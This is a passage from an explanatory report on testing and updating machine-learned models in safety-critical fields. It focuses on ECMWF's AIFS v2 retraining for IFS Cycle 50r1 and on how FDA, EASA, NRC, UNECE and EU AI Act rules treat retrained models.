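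The parallel run did not catch every fault. After the launch, a user pointed out on ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* forum page that the public AIFS files now began at longitude 0° instead of −180°. Software that looked up grid points by their order in the file would have taken London's weather from the middle of the North Pacific. ECMWF had not intended the change and corrected it within about a day. Another user found that ensemble averages were missing for lead times beyond ten days. A scorecard would not have revealed either fault, because the forecasts were sound.

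### A better analysis and a worse forecast

Cycle 50r1 has a new model of the ocean and sea ice, represents snow on the ice, and links the ocean and atmosphere more closely in the analysis. Tony McNally described the new analysis as more accurate (Sleigh 2026, *ECMWF Updates*). IFS forecasts generally improved, but AIFS version 1 did worse when it started from the new analysis. Its errors in temperature two metres above the ground grew by up to 20 per cent (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*).

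*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) tested five learned models on the new analysis over two months. The three fine-tuned models (AIFS version 1.1, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora) lost skill, while the other two (Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet) performed about as well as before. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning fits a model closely to one kind of analysis, which improves its forecasts but makes it more sensitive to changes in the analysis. Five models of different designs are too few to prove this.

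GraphCast's average bias over the northern hemisphere barely changed, but its forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors there grew.

To repair AIFS, ECMWF's researchers needed examples of the new analysis before it entered service. Early versions of Cycle 50r1 provided about five months of it, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using these data. The first was a final round of training on the new data alone. Depending on how fast the model learned, it either overfitted (learned the details of those few months too closely) or failed to learn how the new analysis behaved. Mixing the new data with the older analyses in the last part of training worked better, although the new data made up only about 6 per cent of a seven-year set.

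Whether the repair succeeded depends on what version 2 is compared with:

| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 on the new analysis, against version 1 on the old | The damage done by the change of input | Temperature errors near the ground up to 20% larger |
| Version 2 on the new analysis, against version 1.1 on the new | The benefit of the new version | Version 2 clearly better |
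| Version 2 on the new analysis, against version 1.1 on the old | The change that users see | Mostly better over the first five days, but Arctic temperature errors near the ground up to 30% larger |

Clare and colleagues say that starting from the new analysis no longer degrades the forecast, apart from a small loss in Arctic temperature. A 30 per cent increase in error is not small, but the researchers scored each version against the analysis it started from, so the reference changed as well as the model. For example, if AIFS predicts −20 °C at a point on the ice where the old analysis gives −21 °C and the new one −24 °C, the error rises from 1 to 4 degrees although the forecast is the same. Chantry and colleagues report that the losses are less evident when they score the forecasts against observations.

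Even so, they conclude that version 2 has not fully learned the new temperatures over snow-covered ice. The five months of new data included only one winter month, December. The scorecard tested the model on January to March, a season for which the model had few examples. A scorecard for July might have missed the problem.

ECMWF launched both systems on 12 May 2026 and gave the degradation of version 1 as the reason for changing them on the same day. It also stopped running the four external models. Some had lost skill. Pangu-Weather had not, but ECMWF withdrew it for other reasons, including its lack of rain forecasts and the wider choice of models now available from other weather centres.

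### Requalification by score alone

Version 2 also represents vertical motion more realistically. In the Hadley circulation, air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Version 1.1 did not reproduce this pattern clearly, and its vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 reproduces the pattern correctly, but Clare and colleagues found that this did not directly improve verification scores. One reason may be that the published scorecard does not include vertical motion.

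The false rain in the Fens is the opposite case. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 had equivalent overall skill, but 1.0 produced rain from clear skies and 1.1 did not. Someone choosing between them by score would have had little reason to prefer the repaired version.

A common score can even penalise realism. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on one of two neighbouring towns:

| Forecast | Errors in the two towns | Average squared error |
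|---|---|---|
| 10 mm on the wrong town | 10 and 10 mm | 100 |
| No rain at all | 10 and 0 mm | 50 |
| 5 mm on each town | 5 and 5 mm | 25 |

The first forecast is the only one that warns of a heavy shower, but it scores worst because it counts as wrong in both towns. Training a model to minimise this error therefore favours smooth forecasts. Version 2's forecasts are less smooth than version 1.1's, and Chantry and colleagues accept a slightly larger error because they consider these forecasts more useful.

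That is a reasonable choice, but developers could use the same argument to excuse almost any loss of accuracy. Before the test, they should decide which physical checks a new version must pass and how much accuracy they will give up to pass them. In the invented cooling loop, one check could be that the predicted peak temperature falls when the pumps speed up. A model could fail this check and still predict the peak to within 5 K nearly all the time in steady running, because the flow hardly changes then.

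### The two update cycles

Engineers usually repeat VVUQ because somebody has changed the code itself. AIFS needed new tests although nobody had changed it.

| | IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new version | New science, better use of observations, known faults | New variables or training data, known faults, or a new IFS cycle |
| Time between recent versions | 18 months | 6 months, then about 8 |
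| Forecasts in the main scorecard | More than 420, over 14 months | 180, over 3 months |
| Test phase for users | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Effect on the other system | AIFS needs new tests and probably retraining | None on IFS forecasts at present |

The IFS interval starts in November 2024, when Cycle 49r1 entered service (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). ECMWF declared Cycle 50r1 ready in September 2025, eight months before its launch. ECMWF planned to open the AIFS test phase in late March 2026 but opened it on 14 April, and the launch date stayed the same.

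The researchers' difficulty in updating AIFS in 2026 was getting enough data from an IFS cycle that was not yet in service. Computing time does not explain how long an update takes, since training version 1.1 took only about three days. Training on early versions of the cycle is also risky, because a late change to the code could leave the model fitted to an analysis it will never receive.

Sleigh considers it "highly probable" that each future IFS cycle will require a new version of AIFS. AIFS can also change between cycles, because its forecasts do not feed into the IFS analysis. ECMWF is studying the use of learned corrections in IFS forecasts. If it adopts them, a new version of either system might require tests of both. Other research aims to end learned models' dependence on the IFS by training them to forecast directly from observations.

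The connection also makes it harder to return to the old version. If AIFS version 2 had failed after the launch, version 1 would have been a poor replacement, because ECMWF no longer produced the analysis it was fitted to. ECMWF would have had to restore the old IFS cycle as well, or rely on IFS forecasts until it had repaired AIFS. Anyone who updates a connected simulation code and learned model should therefore keep the old versions of both so that they can be restored together.

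### What a reactor or a hospital can learn from this

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to parallel running because forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right, and a forecast does not change the weather. A model's score in the parallel run is therefore a fair guide to its accuracy in operation. In a hospital or a reactor, by contrast, people or controllers act on the output and change the outcome.

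Weather data are also abundant, but they contain fewer independent cases than forecasts. The 180 ten-day forecasts on the AIFS scorecard overlap heavily, because they all come from three months of one northern winter, which contain only nine separate ten-day periods. Even a centre with decades of records can lack examples of winter sea ice under a new analysis, so a plant with two fast transients a week will find it much harder to collect enough examples.

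ECMWF could also accept a loss in the Arctic in return for gains elsewhere, whereas a hospital cannot justify missing more cases of sepsis on one ward by finding more on another. Forecasters could still consult IFS, but it is not a fully independent fallback, since a serious error in the analysis would affect both systems.

The most useful lesson for other fields is to test the learned model on new inputs before the system that supplies them changes. ECMWF could do this because it owns both systems. It saw the degradation in advance, produced the training data and chose a common launch date. A hospital often buys its prediction model from one company and its records software from another, and neither may know the other's planned changes. Such changes can degrade the model, as happened to the intensive-care model described earlier after a change of data management software.

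Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn organisations that fine-tune their own models on ECMWF's analysis to expect similar losses. Those organisations at least had months of notice and free test data. A hospital could ask for the same in its contracts, including a sample of the new records early enough to test the model on them in shadow mode. If the supplier refuses, the hospital should switch to its fallback on the day of the change and keep the model in shadow mode until it has checked the new results.

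## What do regulators require at each stage?

ECMWF could decide for itself when its new models were ready, but a company that sells medical devices or builds aircraft needs a regulator's approval. None of the regulators discussed here oversees every stage from exploratory use through shadow mode and advice to operation. Most ask for evidence only when someone will rely on the model's output, and leave the earlier stages to the manufacturer or operator. They differ more in what they ask for after retraining.

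### Medicine: exempt advice and regulated devices

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so Kwong and colleagues' kidney model would count as a device even if it only advised surgeons.

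The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency now declines to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the FDA still considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates (National Law Review). Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

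### Change control plans

The manufacturer of a regulated device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model is often such a change. To avoid repeated submissions, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without further review. Plans are optional, as an FDA official explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

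The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise its three parts and worked examples in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Both the parts and the examples also appeared in the December 2024 edition.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. It also states whether people or software will install the change, and whether it will go to every device or only those at certain sites. The FDA recommends that manufacturers propose a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

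The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The test data must be separate from the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the latest version. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor the new version and, where applicable, return to the old one.

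The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the tests control the risks. Changes can interact. For example, raising an alarm threshold or accepting readings from a less sensitive sensor might be harmless alone, but doing both could stop a necessary alarm.

### One retraining inside a plan and one outside it

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

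The original version detects 1,800 of the 2,000 episodes in the test data, a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The retrained version detects 1,790 episodes, so its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower. It misses 60 episodes that the original detected and detects 50 that the original missed. The same calculation as for the retrained cooling-loop model gives 95 per cent confidence that the true loss is below 1.4 points, which is within the 2 points allowed.

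If the false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the new version without a new submission. It updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and files the results in its own quality system.

Because the plan measures the loss from the original version, it also guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over successive updates.

In the FDA's contrasting example, the manufacturer retrains the same software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed. But the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions of a future state.

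A planned change can also need a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In another FDA example, the makers of software that recommends ventilator settings retrain it for a group of patients named in the plan, but then find that they cannot use the reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer) that the protocol specifies. They therefore have to make a new submission.

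An authorised plan is legally binding, although the FDA's guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which is illegal.

The FDA also restricts when an updated version of a device can serve as the comparator for a new one. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan. An updated version can become the comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This gives some protection against bio-creep between products.

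The guidance on change control plans does not require a silent trial, but a manufacturer that includes one in its protocol must run it before each release the protocol covers. This would be sensible for a model like the kidney model, whose fault appeared only when the team ran it on new images. A hospital can also run its own silent trial before it shows staff the output, but the plan does not require this.

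### Aviation: four levels, with rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship to the people who use it. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September. The cooling-loop examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Cooling-loop example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts old temperature records |
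| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Shows the operator a predicted peak |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sets the pumps while an operator supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Sets the pumps in an unstaffed plant |

The levels describe a system's role in service, so shadow mode is not one of them. A model intended for Level 2 may spend months in shadow mode first, but it still needs the evidence required for Level 2 before it can act.

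EASA has not yet turned these levels into binding rules. Its March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. A June 2026 draft adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. These cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

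Until those rules are final, a retrained model on an aircraft comes under the ordinary EU rules for design changes. The manufacturer classifies each change as minor or major. EASA must approve major changes, while an approved design organisation can usually approve minor ones. For learned models, EASA also wants authorities to ask how the operator will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

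In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Retraining a learned model offline produces a new frozen version that can be tested before release. A model that learns during flight may have changed since its last test, so its approval must depend partly on limits to what it can learn and on continuous checks. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a regulation.

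### Nuclear power: existing rules with possible gaps

In its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out four notional levels of AI use: insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. People make the decisions at the first two levels, with more help from the machine at the second. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. An operator moving from one level to the next needs whatever approval the ordinary rules require for the change to its plant or methods, but does not apply for the move itself.

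The commission's assessment of October 2024 examined whether those ordinary rules are adequate for AI. It covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the NRC concluded that they are generally sufficient, though some areas may need clarification. Slides from the NRC list eight categories of possible gap. They include:

- tasks that a rule implicitly assumes a person will do by hand;
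- testing programmes before and during start-up that may leave out AI;
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting;
- software for critical applications.

The second and third gaps matter most for staged deployment. A plant could complete every listed start-up test without testing its learned model, then follow a maintenance schedule that includes no checks for model drift. The Southwest Research Institute recommended that the commission write general guides on issues shared by several gaps. According to the slides, existing professional standards for AI do not readily fill these gaps. In February 2025, the commission was considering more specific requirements for AI, Nextgov reported.

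Nuclear regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plan for retrained models. If a retrained model is part of a method described in the plant's safety analysis report, the operator may need a licence amendment, although the proposal to approve VVUQ programmes could change this. The 50 °F threshold in 10 CFR 50.46 applies only to loss-of-coolant calculations.

In 2026, following an executive order of 29 September, the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its communications. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. Requirements for "SI" may therefore apply to ordinary learned models.

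### Road vehicles: a safety case, monitoring and updates

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to the proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer must present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk). It must also have an audited safety management system for the driving system's whole life, and any virtual tests must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

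After deployment, the manufacturer must continuously monitor the system's performance and report on it. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and this monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This is understandable because no manufacturer could drive hundreds of millions of miles before each release. But monitoring may find a fault only after it has endangered someone, so the manufacturer also needs a quick way to restrict the system. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs explains which occurrences manufacturers should report, without adding obligations.

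The forum's members also drafted a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use a different UN agreement. This regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

UN Regulation No. 156 has governed vehicle software updates since 2021. The manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates and must check whether each update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. Retraining a pedestrian detector could therefore require further approval, while changing a radio menu would not.

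The regulation also requires that a vehicle can return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This protects against a faulty installation, but a new detector could install correctly and still miss more pedestrians in fog than the old one. The manufacturer needs a separate plan for restoring the old detector in that case.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

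The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

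Suppose the invented plant supplies heat to a town and its model is a safety component, which would make it high-risk. The provider's first assessment covers retraining every six months on new records, with fixed inputs and pass marks. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. The provider needs a new assessment if it later adds an unplanned flow sensor and the model's accuracy changes enough to affect compliance. It also needs one if it makes an unplanned change to have the model set the shutdown temperature as well as the pump speed.

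This resembles the FDA's approach, but a new assessment under the Act does not always involve an outside reviewer. For safety components in heat or electricity supply, the provider carries out the assessment itself. If the plant's own engineers substantially modify the model, the plant becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Article 60 of the Act also allows a trial stage, in which a provider can test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The national authority must approve the test plan, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. The cooling-loop engineers needed a seven-month run to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so their test would require the extension.

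The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For aircraft and road vehicles, most of the Act's requirements will apply only through those sectors' own rules, which is why EASA is writing its specifications.

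### The sectors compared

| Rules | Stages they recognise | Who approves a move | What a retrained model needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Exempt advice or regulated device | The FDA at first, then the manufacturer within an authorised plan | No submission if the plan covers the change; otherwise usually a new one | Law in force; guidance not binding |
| EU aviation | Levels 0 to 3 | EASA, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | Approval as a design change | Certification rules in force; AI specifications in draft |
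| US nuclear power | Four notional levels | The operator, or the NRC where the licence must change | The same review as other changes to the plant or its methods | Existing rules in force; AI gaps under study |
| UN vehicle rules | Approved for road use or not | The national approval authority | An extended or new approval if the update affects an approved system | Update rules in force; driverless regulation adopted in June 2026 |
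| EU AI Act | Real-world testing, then market use | The national authority for a test; the provider or an outside body for market use | A new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |

None of these rules requires shadow mode for every learned model. A shadow run usually happens only if the operator chooses it or the manufacturer writes it into a plan or safety case.

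### Does calling a tool advisory reduce the burden more than the risk?

Critics of light regulation for advisory tools argue that it reduces the regulatory burden by more than the difference in risk justifies. In US medicine, the difference in burden can be large, since an advisory tool that qualifies for exemption needs neither FDA authorisation nor a change control plan. The difference in risk depends on how often people catch the tool's errors.

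We can make a rough comparison using the hypothetical operator from the discussion of advisory use if we assume that every wrong prediction leads to a wrong decision when the model acts alone.

| Wrong decisions | Model acts alone | Model advises the operator | Operator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Fast transients | 40% | 31% | 20% |

Making the model advisory removes less than a quarter of the wrong decisions in transients. It increases the number of wrong decisions in steady running, because the operator sometimes overrules a good prediction. Any reduction in risk is far too small to justify exempting the model from review.

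The claim is weaker as a criticism of the whole US system, because the FDA still regulates advisory software that reads images or predicts an urgent event. This covers many cases in which a doctor has little time or no independent way to check the software's output. But the exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let a professional review its reasoning, and a busy doctor may accept a clearly explained recommendation without reading the explanation.

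Under EASA's approach, a tool used by an aviation organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

No regulator here has measured burden and risk on a common scale, so the claim remains a judgement. The claim is most convincing for exempt clinical tools whose advice staff rarely check. The FDA could test it by asking the makers of these tools to report how many deliberately wrong recommendations staff accept.
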